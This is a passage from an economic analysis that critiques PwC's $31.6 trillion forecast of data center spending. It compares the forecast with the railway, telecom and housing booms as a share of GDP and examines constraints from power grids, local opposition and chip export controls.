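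With all three, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks. The first two lower the initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, or roughly $16 trillion. Actual AI investment in 2026 is far lower, at about $1 trillion.

Several features of the model raise its estimate. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), says the model uses a single planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI markets work. But the planner counts every benefit to society, while a company counts only what it can charge for. The model also leaves out shortages of training data, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it assumes software can replace people in every task, although physical work would also require robots. Other omissions, such as progress in technologies unrelated to AI, lower the estimate.

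Epoch AI also warns users that strange results from GATE may occur because the computer failed to find the planner's best choice. It suggests changing the settings slightly to see whether the answer changes sharply. Golub, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, nevertheless thought it was a rich framework for linking AI and investment.

Potlogea and Ho aren't sure why real investment is so much lower than in the GATE model, but suggest possible reasons including future regulation, taxes and caution. They take the gap as some evidence that the world is investing too little in AI. It is at least as strong evidence that the model is missing something important. GATE is therefore a poor guide to what companies will spend in any particular year.

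Its central argument is harder to dismiss. If there is only a 5% chance that this year's spending will bring full automation a year closer, that chance is worth $2.5 trillion to society, based on the same $50 trillion figure. That is more than twice what the world is investing in AI in 2026. Even someone who finds GATE's forecasts absurd could accept that a small chance of very broad automation would justify a lot of data centers.

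### What PwC assumes about AI

PwC's forecast does not allow for that possibility. Even in its faster case, PwC treats AI as a digital service that spreads through an economy growing at its usual pace.

PwC's $31.6 trillion forecast implies that data center spending will take roughly the same share of the world economy in 2050 as it does now. Goldman Sachs' estimates imply that world output is about $111 trillion. If output grows by 3% a year after inflation, data center spending on PwC's path rises from 0.7% of output in 2026 to 0.9% in 2030, then falls to 0.8% by 2050.

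PwC's estimate would probably be far too low if AI automated much more work. At 6% growth, world output would be about $450 trillion in 2050, and 0.8% of that would be $3.6 trillion, twice PwC's figure for the year. The share would probably rise too, because companies would shift some spending from wages to computers. Epoch AI says investment could exceed 10% of output. At half that level, the world would spend over $22 trillion in 2050 alone. Very capable AI might also find cheaper ways to make chips and build data centers, which would reduce spending unless people used the savings to buy more computing.

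If AI disappointed, spending could fall below PwC's slower case of $22 trillion. If spending followed PwC's path to 2030 and then dropped to the $441 billion a year in Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario, the total through 2050 would be $13.5 trillion. Adding ordinary computing at McKinsey's rate of about $300 billion a year would bring the total to $19.5 trillion, though some spending would be counted twice. Spending by companies other than the five Wachter and Wachter cover could raise it to about $22 trillion.

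That means PwC's slower case looks much like one in which AI is very useful but stops improving. If AI revenue were too low for companies even to replace their chips, only ordinary computing would remain after 2030, and the 25-year total would be about $11 trillion.

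## How the sum compares with railways, electrification and the internet

The railway, electrification and internet booms offer some evidence of what happens to spending once companies stop expanding, but PwC uses them mainly to show how big its forecast is. It writes that the AI cycle "dwarfs all three". It adds that spending on the earlier technologies tailed off as the networks matured, while spending on AI shows no sign of ending.

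According to PwC's method note, building the railways of the UK and the US between 1840 and 1900 cost $0.72 trillion, and building the internet between 1996 and 2001 cost $3.29 trillion, both in 2025 dollars. The $31.6 trillion estimate is about 44 times the railway figure and nearly 10 times the internet figure. PwC calls it "orders of magnitude" larger than either, which overstates the gap with the internet, since that gap is just under one order of magnitude. PwC gives no figure for electrification.

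### Checking the dollar totals

The totals cover very different periods and places, so it helps to divide each one by its number of years:

| PwC's figures | Period | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, UK and US | 1840–1900 | $0.72 trillion | $12 billion |
| Internet, US | 1996–2001 | $3.29 trillion | $548 billion |
| Data centers, world | 2026–50 | $31.6 trillion | $1,264 billion |
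| Data centers, US only | 2026–50 | $15.1 trillion | $604 billion |

On PwC's own numbers, the US would spend only 10% more per year on data centers than it spent on the internet.

But the internet figure looks wrong. PwC cites USTelecom, the trade association for American broadband companies. Its *2020 Broadband Capex Report* (2021) lists the industry's capital spending for each year, which adds up to $513 billion from 1996 through 2001. Consumer prices have roughly doubled since then, so that is about $1 trillion in 2025 dollars, less than a third of PwC's figure.

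USTelecom's *2024 Broadband Capex Report* (2025) gives a total of $2.2 trillion for 1996 through 2024. Adjusted for inflation, that is about $3.4 trillion, which is so close to PwC's $3.29 trillion that PwC may have added up the wrong years. It may also have counted other kinds of spending, since it cites Federal Reserve research too. If $1 trillion is right, PwC has understated the difference, because its data center forecast would be more than 30 times the cost of the internet build-out.

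### Why consumer prices understate old projects

PwC adjusted the railway figure for inflation using US consumer prices. The result shows how many ordinary goods the money would have bought, but not how large the sum was relative to the economy of the time.

Ahamed (2026), in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, writes that American railroad construction peaked in the early 1870s at $400 million a year. Consumer prices have risen about 27-fold since then, so that is about $11 billion in today's money. Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026 is about 20 times as much. But $400 million was nearly 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP) at the time, and 5% of today's GDP is about $1.5 trillion.

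PwC took its price data from MeasuringWorth, a website whose own guide, *Explaining the Measures of Worth*, warns about this. Officer and Williamson give the example of the Empire State Building, which cost $41 million in 1931. That is equivalent to $606 million in 2011 if adjusted for consumer prices, but $8.09 billion if measured as the same share of GDP. For business and government investments, they prefer the GDP deflator, a price index that covers everything the economy produces, to consumer prices, but the deflator makes the building look slightly cheaper still. For judging a project's importance to society as a whole, they recommend its share of GDP.

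### Past booms as a share of GDP

By that measure, the biggest railway boom was far larger than today's AI boom. According to *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010), private investors put about £44 million into railways in 1847, at the peak of the British Railway Mania, when the national government's whole budget was about £50 million. Odlyzko equates that investment to more than $1 trillion for the US economy of 2009, which is about 7% of GDP.

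Ahamed estimates that US railroad construction averaged about 2.5% of GDP in the 1870s and 1880s. The share may have been about as high earlier, since a College of William and Mary working paper quoted by the forum commenter tripletao gives 2.5% for the 1830s and 1840s and 2.9% for the 1850s. Some figures are higher, such as the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky's 6%, which Advisor Perspectives (2025) repeats, but that could only describe an exceptional year.

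In more recent booms, telecoms spending peaked at 1.2% of US GDP in 2000 and housing spending at 6.6% in 2005, according to figures from the investment firm Apollo in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing* (Slok, 2026).

| Spending | Share of GDP | Source |
|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1847 | about 7% | Odlyzko |
| US railroads, early 1870s peak | nearly 5% | Ahamed |
| US railroads, 1870s and 1880s average | 2.5% | Ahamed |
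| US telecoms, 2000 | 1.2% | Slok |
| AI in the US, 2026 | 1.8% | Goldman Sachs |
| AI in the US, 2028 forecast | 2.8% | Goldman Sachs |
| AI worldwide, 2028 forecast | 1.4% | Goldman Sachs |

Goldman Sachs estimates that investment in earlier general-purpose technologies peaked at 2% to 5% of GDP and concludes that AI is within that range. Slok's figure for 2027 to 2029 is about 3% of US GDP a year, but it counts all spending by American hyperscalers, including what they build abroad.

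AI investment already exceeds that of the telecoms boom but is well short of the railway peaks. The comparison with telecoms, however, depends on what counts as building the internet. The 1.2% figure covers spending by the companies that ran the networks, but leaves out most of the computers that other businesses bought to use them. According to Ahamed, all US investment in information technology rose from 3% of GDP to nearly 5% during the same boom. Since equipment makes up most of PwC's forecast, this broader figure may be the fairer comparison.

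The AI buildout does stand out for its speed. Slok calculates that data center capex is adding about 0.85 percentage points of GDP a year between 2025 and 2027, compared with 0.5 for housing at its fastest and about 0.15 for telecoms.

PwC's forecast looks much smaller as a share of output, since it stays below 1% of world output if the economy grows by 3% a year. The share in 2050 would still be only about 1.0% if growth were 2%, the historical trend rate in the *Annual Economic Report 2026* from the Bank for International Settlements, which advises the world's central banks. At 2% growth, the American part of the forecast averages about 1.6% of US output over the 25 years, well below the 2.5% that railroads took for two decades.

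PwC's claim looks stronger when measured by cumulative totals. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Infrastructure Week* (2017) calculates that the 1956 law behind the Interstate Highway System committed 6.1% of that year's GDP to highways. PwC expects the US to spend about half of one year's GDP on data centers by 2050, which would be far larger than the Interstate commitment relative to GDP. But Britain spent more than a quarter of a year's GDP on the Railway Mania in about five years.

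### Whether earlier waves tailed off

PwC thinks AI spending won't tail off as earlier waves did, because chips need replacing so often. Railroads are a good test of this because there are detailed records of what they spent. Ulmer (1954), in *Long-Term Trends*, separated American railroads' spending on expansion from their spending on replacement. The amounts are yearly averages in 1929 dollars:

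| Period | Expansion | Replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1876–86 | $326 million | $194 million | $520 million |
| 1886–97 | $253 million | $287 million | $540 million |
| 1897–1920 | $256 million | $426 million | $682 million |
| 1920–34 | $141 million | $503 million | $644 million |
| 1934–48 | –$67 million | $526 million | $459 million |

Railway expansion slowed, but spending on replacement kept rising for 70 years. Total spending peaked around 1911, more than a decade after PwC's count of railway costs ends. In the five years around 1948, when the network was no longer growing much, railroads still spent more than in the 1880s.

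Railroad spending shifted toward shorter-lived equipment, as PwC forecasts for data centers. Trains and other equipment, which wore out faster than track, rose from 9% of the railroads' capital in 1880 to 35% in 1951. But railroads used up only about 2.4% of the value of their capital each year in the 1940s, compared with 20% for chips on a five-year cycle.

Telecoms spending fell much faster after its peak, from $118.1 billion in 2000 to $57 billion in 2003, and then levelled off. In 2025 dollars, broadband companies spent roughly $100 billion every year from 2003 through 2020 and about $92 billion in 2024, less than half of the peak.

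PwC's own April infrastructure forecast complicates its claim about electrification. PwC expects the world to spend $25 trillion on power through 2050, not far short of the data center total, even though electrification began in the nineteenth century.

Spending on earlier waves of infrastructure shrank relative to the economy. US railroads spent $644 million a year between 1920 and 1934, equal to about 0.6% of 1929 GDP, down from 2.5% in the 1870s and 1880s. PwC expects data centers to avoid that decline. Chips are short-lived, so data centers will probably need more replacement spending than railroads did, but owners may not want to replace everything.

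Railroads also needed less new capital as they matured. Ulmer found that an extra dollar of yearly output took $3.10 of net investment between 1880 and 1900, but $0.74 between 1920 and 1950. Companies had built their first lines with far more capacity than they needed, and better trains and track later let them carry more on the same routes. Faster chips could similarly reduce the new investment data centers need, unless demand for computing grows as quickly as PwC assumes.

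### What happened to investors and users

The British railway investors of the 1840s did badly. Odlyzko quotes a letter from the novelist Charlotte Brontë, whose railway shares, originally priced at £50, had risen to £120 and paid a 10% dividend for some years. By the end of 1849 they were worth £20. Construction continued, and investment in 1850 was still higher than in any year before 1845, because companies would rather finish their lines and earn a small return than abandon them and get nothing. Britain ended up with a national network that was very useful to travelers.

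American railroads relied more on debt. According to Ahamed, they raised over three-quarters of their money by selling bonds. The network doubled from 35,000 to 70,000 miles between 1865 and 1872, but by the fall of 1872 barely 100 of the 350 companies were paying dividends. Jay Cooke, the country's best-known banker, had promised to raise $100 million for a second transcontinental line but had raised only $14 million by early 1873. He began lending the railroad money from his own bank, which failed that September. The New York Stock Exchange closed for ten days.

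Within two years of the 1873 crash, a third of American railroad bonds had stopped paying interest. Other companies defaulted too, and BCA Research's *When Capex Booms Turn Into Busts* (2025) puts the losses on corporate bonds between 1873 and 1875 at 36% of face value. The crash set the network back by about five years. Investors then returned for further booms in 1881 and 1893.

The telecoms boom also disappointed many investors, although it left a lot of useful infrastructure and the internet became central to the economy. Odlyzko calls the new long-distance fiber networks in the US, which cost around $100 billion, one of the two biggest real investment disasters of the internet bubble.

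If AI spending fell as far as telecoms spending did, the $1.5 trillion that TrendForce forecasts nine companies will spend in 2027 would drop to about $720 billion. PwC's total would allow for a fall about that severe.

However, an AI crash would probably leave less behind than the railway and internet crashes did. Track and fiber could serve customers for decades after their first owners went bankrupt. A failed data center's buildings and power connections would also last, but most chips bought in 2027 would be out of date by the mid-2030s, so cheap secondhand computing would help users for only a few years.

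The BIS is more worried about the wider economy. It compares the AI boom to canals, railways and the dot-com boom, which it says ended in "economy-wide recessions" (Axios, *The AI boom's historical warning*, 2026). Slok adds that the recession after the telecoms boom was the mildest since the Second World War. The next recession was severe because housing investment fell much further, from 6.2% to 3.0% of GDP in about three years. At 3% of GDP, AI investment would have further to fall than telecoms investment did.

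### How earlier forecasts fared

In the late 1990s, telecoms companies and their investors widely repeated a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. It was actually doubling about once a year. Over five years, doubling annually multiplies traffic by 32, while doubling every 100 days multiplies it by about 300,000. Companies that built for the faster rate went bankrupt even though traffic grew enormously.

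Forecasts of electricity use went wrong in much the same way. In 1999 the energy analysts Peter Huber and Mark Mills predicted that the internet economy could be using half of America's electricity within ten years. In 2010 data centers used about 2%, and even with computers in homes and offices included, the total was far below half. Equipment had become much more efficient, and use hadn't grown fast enough to offset that.

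This matters because PwC's forecast assumes that new uses will absorb most of the gains from better chips. But those old forecasts don't show that PwC's estimate is too high. Data centers' electricity use has grown quickly since AI took off, and companies have repeatedly raised their AI spending plans during 2026. PwC's growth rates are also much lower than the mistaken ones investors relied on in the 1990s.

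Some long-range forecasts have been good. Odlyzko found that British railway promoters in the 1830s estimated demand very accurately. Their successors in the 1840s did much worse, even though the technology and country were the same and they had ten more years of experience to draw on. Reliable figures showed that the new lines wouldn't attract enough traffic, but investors ignored the figures until the lines opened.

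### What analogy can establish

Earlier booms show that an economy can devote several percent of its output to a new technology, and that a technology can succeed after its investors lose their money. But they can't be used to estimate how likely either outcome is for AI, because there have been only a few booms of this size and people remember the ones that ended spectacularly. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) calls the comparison with earlier booms "useful but dangerous" because AI has different supply chains and makes money in different ways.

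*The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, models companies competing for a few dominant positions. Each one invests partly to take business from the others, which is worth a lot to the winner but little to society. In the model's conservative case, companies invest about 50% more than would be efficient. Railway companies had a similar problem when they built competing lines to the same towns, which makes the comparison with AI more persuasive. But the 50% estimate depends on the model's assumptions about competition, and the waste would be smaller if AI has room for many profitable suppliers.

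Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, describes the British railway mania of the 1830s, which was huge and wildly speculative, like that of the 1840s, but made money for its investors. Share prices fell after the first excitement, but a few years later the lines turned out to be profitable. Odlyzko argues that this encouraged the much larger mania of the 1840s, because many people who had seen skeptics proved wrong about railways concluded that the skeptics were wrong again.

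## Limits from electricity, local opposition and trade controls

Earlier booms ended when investors stopped paying, but data center spending could also fall short because builders can't get enough electricity, local permission or chips. These limits vary from place to place, so the table shows where PwC expects the money to go. It includes one scenario in which governments tightly restrict exports of advanced chips and another in which they want critical computing done in their own countries.

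| Spending in 2026–50, in trillions | Central scenario | Tight chip controls | Domestic hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | $16.5 | $13.8 | $13.7 |
| US alone | $15.1 | not given | about $12.2 |
| Asia-Pacific | $8.2 | $6.4 | about $8.8 |
| Europe | $5.6 | $4.3 | about $5.7 |
| Middle East | $1.1 | about $0.8 | $1.0 |
| Africa | $0.255 | $0.193 | $0.284 |
| World | $31.6 | $25.5 | $29.5 |

The entries marked "about" are calculated from percentages or changes that PwC reports, except for Europe under domestic hosting, which is the world total minus the other regions. For that entry, PwC says only that Europe stays close to its central forecast.

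### How tight chip controls would work

In this scenario, existing export controls between the US and China return to the worst level of the trade war and stay there. Advanced GPUs become hard to buy in many more countries, and retaliatory limits on raw materials slow the whole chip supply chain. CPUs stay fairly easy to get because their supply is more diverse, so the restrictions affect AI projects most.

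PwC expects annual spending to fall to about half the central forecast by 2030, roughly $550 billion instead of $1.1 trillion. By 2050 it is 8% above the central forecast, at about $1.9 trillion. If spending recovered steadily between those two points, the 25-year total would be about $6.2 trillion lower, almost exactly the shortfall PwC reports, and annual spending wouldn't catch up with the central forecast until about 2047. Most of the shortfall is a permanent loss, because the extra 8% in 2050 is only about $140 billion a year, and making up the shortfall at that rate would take more than 40 years.

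Halving world spending is a drastic assumption. The Americas account for 52% of the central total. If their share is similar in 2030, world spending would fall by only about half even if every other region stopped buying completely, so PwC must be assuming a large drop in the US too. PwC says American projects would suffer in the near term because they rely so heavily on GPUs, then recover with help from the country's own chip industry. The scenario therefore resembles a breakdown in chip supply more than a policy of keeping American chips away from rivals.

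Over the full period, the Americas lose 16% of their spending, Asia-Pacific 22%, Europe 23%, Africa 24% and the Middle East 29%. Africa loses a larger share than Asia-Pacific, which includes China, even though the controls don't target Africa, because it has little chip industry and weak access to advanced equipment. Countries that supply something chipmakers need, such as Germany with its precision equipment and materials, do better.

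### How domestic hosting would work

In the other scenario, demand for computing stays about the same, but governments and regulated industries become reluctant to rely on foreign data centers. They move the work they consider essential to domestic data centers, including cloud storage, AI for public services and banking, and a small amount of AI training. Other work can still move freely across borders.

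PwC describes the result as redistribution rather than reduction because the world total falls by only 6.7%. But US spending falls by $2.9 trillion and world spending by $2.1 trillion, so increases elsewhere offset only about $0.8 trillion of the US decline.

That is surprising, because domestic hosting should make computing more expensive to provide. Suppose two countries in different time zones each need 100 MW of servers at their busiest hour, but only 50 MW when the other is busiest. A shared hub would need 150 MW, while two national systems would need 200 MW. PwC doesn't explain what outweighs this effect. It may be that the workloads countries bring home need cheaper equipment, since PwC says the cloud and storage part relies mainly on CPUs.

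The redistribution is easier to see within regions. In Asia-Pacific, spending rises in India, Vietnam, Indonesia, the Philippines and Thailand, which have large populations and rely on computing elsewhere. It falls in Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Hong Kong. An earlier PwC report listed all five among the seven territories that held 90% of the region's capacity. In Europe, the UK gains most, and Türkiye and Poland also gain. Ireland, the Netherlands and Germany lose some of the computing work they do for their neighbors.

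Singapore has a lot to lose. PwC's central forecast puts spending in six Southeast Asian countries at $1.29 trillion through 2050, more than in the whole Middle East. Annual spending in the six countries rises from about $36 billion to $69.7 billion, and Singapore's share grows from about 19% to 27%, based on the figures in Wilkinson and Mason's article. Much of Singapore's growth depends on doing work for other countries.

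PwC thinks a more divided world would probably have elements of both scenarios, but it gives no combined total. If the two percentage reductions compounded, the total would be about $23.8 trillion, not far above the $22 trillion in the slower-adoption case.

### Whether electricity is the binding constraint

PwC considers power a bigger problem than trade and calls it the binding constraint in every scenario. A constraint is binding if relaxing it would lead to more building. If a developer has chips, money and customers but no grid connection, power is the binding constraint, and extra chips wouldn't help.

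There is plenty of evidence of a shortage. The International Energy Agency's (IEA) annual *World Energy Outlook*, published on 19 November 2026, projects that data centers will use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). They used 485 in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a summary of its April analysis. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, and using 1,000 a year means an average draw of about 114 GW.

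Planned data center projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grid can support, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Jiemian News, a Chinese outlet, reported from the same IEA outlook that in some of the main growth markets, planned data centers would need more power than the current peak demand of all customers combined.

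Denmark and Finland are among the Nordic countries that PwC recommends as an alternative to crowded Western European markets. PwC notes that electricity in the Nordic countries costs 40–50% less than in other parts of Europe. A region with low prices has plenty of power to sell, but its grid may not be able to deliver several hundred megawatts to one new site. Low prices may also attract more applications to connect than the grid can handle.

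However, planned projects are a poor measure of what companies will build. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the IEA counted 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 GW. The IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* reports that 140 proposed schemes in the UK alone could also need 50 GW, which is 5 GW more than the country's peak demand. Britain is very unlikely to build as much capacity as those 93 sites combined. Developers can apply for power in several places and build in only one, so speculative applications lengthen the queue for everyone.

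The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* found more than 2,500 GW of projects stalled waiting for a grid connection. That total includes power plants and batteries as well as large customers, so it doesn't measure data center demand. The IEA thinks reforms could allow up to 1,600 GW of these projects to connect, but that annual grid spending also needs to rise by 50% by 2030.

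Equipment also takes years to arrive. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter summary of the agency's work by currentclimatedp, gives lead times of two to three years for transformers and five years for gas turbines. Manufacturers are expanding existing factories modestly and building few new ones. They have some reason for caution, since a factory built for a boom could sit idle once it ends.

### Bringing their own power

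Some developers are trying to avoid the queue by generating electricity on site. The slides for the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) show 47 GW of onsite gas projects planned for American data centers. Land clearing or construction has started on about a fifth of them. currentclimatedp gives a broader count of 70 GW of proposed onsite power, of which 5.6 GW is under construction.

Onsite power is expensive because a data center without a grid connection needs spare generators for breakdowns and sudden changes in load. The IEA calculates that developers have to build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than they need. At the $2,500 per kilowatt that Lee and Greenbaum assume for new power, supplying 1 GW would then cost $3.3 billion to $4.3 billion instead of $2.5 billion.

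The power plant still costs much less than the computers. At JLL's upper price, the equipment for a 1 GW data center costs $25 billion. If it lasts five years, leaving it idle for one year wastes about $5 billion, more than the cost of the power plant. A developer who can get turbines quickly therefore has good reason to pay for them.

Most data center developers can't get gas turbines quickly. Turbine orders rose 70% in 2025, and the IEA doubts that onsite generation is necessarily a faster way to power data centers at scale. It expects about 15–27 GW of onsite gas to power data centers by 2030, mostly in the US. That would help, but most data centers would still need the grid.

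Flexible electricity use could help at lower cost. Grids need enough capacity for the busiest hours of the year, so they have spare capacity at other times. If a data center agrees to use batteries or cut its demand during the busiest hours, the grid company may be able to connect it without first building a new line. The IEA recommends offering faster connections to data centers that agree to this. It estimates that data centers could have 20–25 GW of batteries by 2030, partly because AI computing makes their power use swing by more than half within a second.

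### Evidence that other things bind too

Other shortages can hold up data centres even when they have electricity. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026) lists chips, turbines and transformers as in tight supply. The IEA expects a shortage of the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. According to Fierce Network, Goldman Sachs also mentions permits and skilled workers such as electricians.

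PwC's own results also don't fit very well with its description of power as the binding constraint. Faster AI adoption raises spending by 58% worldwide and 64% in the Americas, but builders couldn't supply the extra computing if power were already limiting construction everywhere in the central scenario. Only Europe, where spending rises 23%, looks short of power. If adoption were slower, owners of half-empty data centers would need customers more than electricity.

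In PwC's method, electricity prices and transmission losses mainly affect where data centers go, while demand determines the global load. The IEA data used to estimate that load may partly reflect the agency's view of what grids can supply, but PwC doesn't describe any separate limit on power.

PwC's central forecast would probably fit within the electricity the IEA expects to be available by 2030. The spending on buildings that PwC forecasts for 2026 would pay for about 21 GW of capacity. Five years at that rate would add about 105 GW, close to the 97 GW that JLL expects the world to add by 2030. The IEA's 2025 figure and JLL's estimate of existing capacity suggest that data centers draw a little over half of their capacity on average. At that level, the 200 GW that JLL expects in total by 2030 would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year, which is close to the IEA's forecast.

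The IEA expects about $4 trillion of investment in data centers by 2030, after $565 billion in 2025, according to Jiemian News. If the $4 trillion covers 2026 to 2030, it is about 15% less than the $4.7 trillion that PwC's path implies.

A shortage of power is a bigger problem for the more ambitious forecasts. Goldman Sachs expects data centers' power demand to grow 2.7-fold between 2025 and 2030, according to Fierce Network, while the IEA expects it to double. Starting from 485 terawatt-hours, growth at Goldman Sachs' rate would put 2030 demand about 310 terawatt-hours above the IEA's figure. Assuming the same average utilization, that difference would require more than 60 GW of extra data center capacity, which would cost roughly $2.3 trillion to build and equip at JLL's prices. If the grids aren't ready, that spending will be delayed or won't happen.

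### When a bottleneck delays spending and when it reduces it

Suppose a 100 MW data center is due to open in 2028 and needs $2.5 billion of equipment at opening and every five years after that. If it opens on time, its owner buys equipment in 2028, 2033, 2038, 2043 and 2048, for a total of $12.5 billion by 2050. If the grid connection comes three years late, the owner buys equipment in 2031, 2036, 2041 and 2046, for a total of $10 billion. The fifth purchase still happens, but in 2051, after the forecast ends.

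A short delay would have a fairly small effect on global spending. If annual spending stayed at $800 billion for two extra years and then followed PwC's path two years late, the total would fall by about $2 trillion, or 6%. The tight chip controls would reduce the total by three times as much because spending would stay low for much longer.

Delays can permanently reduce construction if, in the meantime, customers lose interest, lenders decide that AI isn't earning enough, or better chips and software let existing sites do the work. The IEA says that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, but that newer uses, such as making videos or running agents, can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text question. A developer who waits three years could therefore need a much smaller or larger data center.

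Some cities also have no land or grid capacity to spare, and waiting won't change that. Their projects have to go elsewhere, and the world total falls only if nowhere else is suitable. Most computing work can move, although the new site may have other drawbacks.

High electricity prices alone are unlikely to reduce spending much. In October an H100 chip rented for about 18 times the cost of its electricity, so doubling the price of electricity would raise the owner's costs by only about 5% of the rent. Developers have more trouble getting grid connections and equipment than affordable energy. If connections stay scarce, owners may spend more on chips because they replace old ones sooner.

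The IEA expects bottlenecks mostly to cause delay. In April it wrote that they had made the most aggressive near-term forecasts less likely, but that investment in removing them could lead to higher electricity use after 2030. If that is right, PwC's total is less at risk than many of the forecasts for 2027. Some of the spending that grids delay this decade would arrive in the 2030s, when PwC's figures imply a period of weak spending.

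### Local opposition

Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition to data centers in the US, counted 75 projects worth $130 billion that opponents blocked or delayed in early 2026. That is about a third of what the US would spend in 2026, assuming its share of PwC's $800 billion for that year matches its share of the 25-year total.

The comparison probably overstates the power of opposition. A large project's price covers several years of spending, and the count includes both canceled and delayed projects. A company that loses a vote in one county may also build in another. About 700 data centers are under construction in the US, according to a Fierce Network headline.

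If half of the $130 billion in projects were never built anywhere, the loss would be $65 billion, or 0.4% of the $15.1 trillion PwC expects the US to spend. The same loss every year until 2050 would total about $1.6 trillion, or 11%. The loss would be larger if the project values left out later rounds of equipment. Opposition therefore makes much difference to the total only if it persists and developers can't easily avoid it by moving.

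Protesters are worried about the environment, the use of resources, and how AI could affect jobs and society, according to the IEEE Communications Society's technology blog. Developers can sometimes address complaints about water or noise by changing a data center's design, but those changes won't satisfy people who object to AI itself.

Another common complaint is that data centers raise electricity bills, which is sometimes true. Suppose a grid costs $1 billion a year to run and delivers 10 terawatt-hours, so customers pay $100 per megawatt-hour for the grid. If a new data center uses another 2 terawatt-hours and the existing lines can handle it, that charge falls to about $83. If the data center requires new lines costing $400 million a year and all customers share the cost, the charge rises to about $117. The IEA compared US states and several countries between 2019 and 2024 and found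 that growing demand didn't necessarily come with higher prices. But its April summary warns that data centers are more likely than most customers to need new lines and power plants, and that their operators often request larger connections than they use at first. Regulators can protect households by charging data centers for what is built for them.

Amsterdam banned new data centers in 2025 because of limited land and grid capacity, and Ireland increasingly ties permission to renewable energy and investment in the grid. By contrast, PwC says American states have generally helped developers, which is partly why it expects the US to stay so far ahead.

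That support may be weakening. In the November 2026 midterm elections, candidates of both parties campaigned on electricity bills, which they blamed on data centers, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* by the law firm WilmerHale. The AI policy publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But local votes matter most to a developer who needs a building permit. PwC lists community consent among the forces that determine where spending goes, but it doesn't estimate how much opposition could reduce the total.

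### How the trade scenarios compare with events

By December 2026, there was no sign of the collapse in spending that the chip-control scenario describes. The scenario puts world spending at $550 billion in 2030, well below what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone planned to spend in 2026. A severe trade war could still cut spending that far, but only if it affected American buyers as well as Chinese ones.

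The US has also both tightened and loosened its controls, whereas the scenario assumes that they become tight and stay tight. The earlier PwC report on Asia-Pacific describes a US measure that limited how much AI computing American companies could deploy outside favored "Tier 1" territories. The government rescinded it in May 2025, then announced new steps to tighten chip controls worldwide. A company planning a data center in Malaysia or the UAE has to consider that the rules could change before the center opens, which may discourage some projects even when the rules are loose.

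There are more signs of the retaliation in PwC's scenario. The IEA reports that trade restrictions have targeted batteries, which smooth out AI data centers' power use, and critical minerals for advanced power electronics. China is a major producer of some of these inputs. Such restrictions could slow construction in the US even if its supply of chips were secure.

China's latest proposed export controls concern AI technology more than raw materials. The draft, published on 16 October 2026, covers 23 AI technologies, including ones involving models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. It would apply to deploying restricted models overseas, but not to foreigners using them over the internet or to technology that is already public through open-source releases.

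Neither of PwC's scenarios covers this. If the rules took effect in that form, a Chinese company might find it easier to serve foreign customers from data centers in China than to install its models abroad. That would move some spending toward China. Domestic hosting rules in the customers' countries would have the opposite effect, and a customer subject to both sets of rules might have to use a different model.

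The domestic-hosting scenario looks closer to what governments are already doing, such as Japan's data center program and the Philippines' AI plan. The Philippines would gain under this scenario, but Japan is one of the countries that would lose, because PwC assumes in its central scenario that Japan will do work for other countries. Japan's program could help it keep that work, or at least replace some of it with demand at home. A national program doesn't always add to world spending, because a government may pay for capacity that a company would otherwise have built.

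The Middle East is exposed to risks that PwC didn't model. PwC expects the region's share of world spending to grow fastest, because governments there can coordinate land, power and permits through a single office. But the forecast depends on the region attracting AI work that could be done anywhere, and customers may be less willing to send that work to a region at war. The IEA wrote in April that attackers had targeted data centers in conflict zones, and that the energy crisis linked to the Middle East conflict could affect where companies build. The war has also disrupted gas markets and raised the cost of generating electricity in many regions, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026).

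Even a severe setback in the Gulf would have little effect on the $31.6 trillion total, because the region accounts for about 3.5% of it. If half of that spending never happened, the world total would fall by less than 2%, and some of the work would move to other countries. The consequences would be much worse for Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE, which PwC identifies as the places most exposed to chip controls.

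PwC doesn't model a case in which governments restrict AI development itself. Chip controls limit who can buy equipment and hosting rules limit where it goes, but a cap on how much computing companies may use to train a model would directly limit one of the main reasons for buying it. If companies could still run existing models for customers, they would keep buying chips to run them and to replace old ones. If a rule also stopped them from deploying more capable models, much of the new demand might never appear. The US accounts for nearly half of the forecast, so a restriction there alone could change the total far more than losing all spending in the Middle East.

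## Whether AI revenue and borrowing can pay for it

PwC is confident that the capital exists, but it also warns that AI revenue has to keep rising for decades. Both can be true because banks, bond funds and pension funds have plenty of money but will put it into data centers only while they expect to get it back.

### From users to chips

Nearly all of the money must eventually come from people and businesses that use AI, or from advertisers who want to reach them. Suppose a law firm pays $100 for software that reads contracts. The software company pays $60 of that to a model developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and the developer pays $40 to a cloud provider for computing. The cloud provider uses the $40 to pay for chips, buildings and electricity, and keeps whatever is left.

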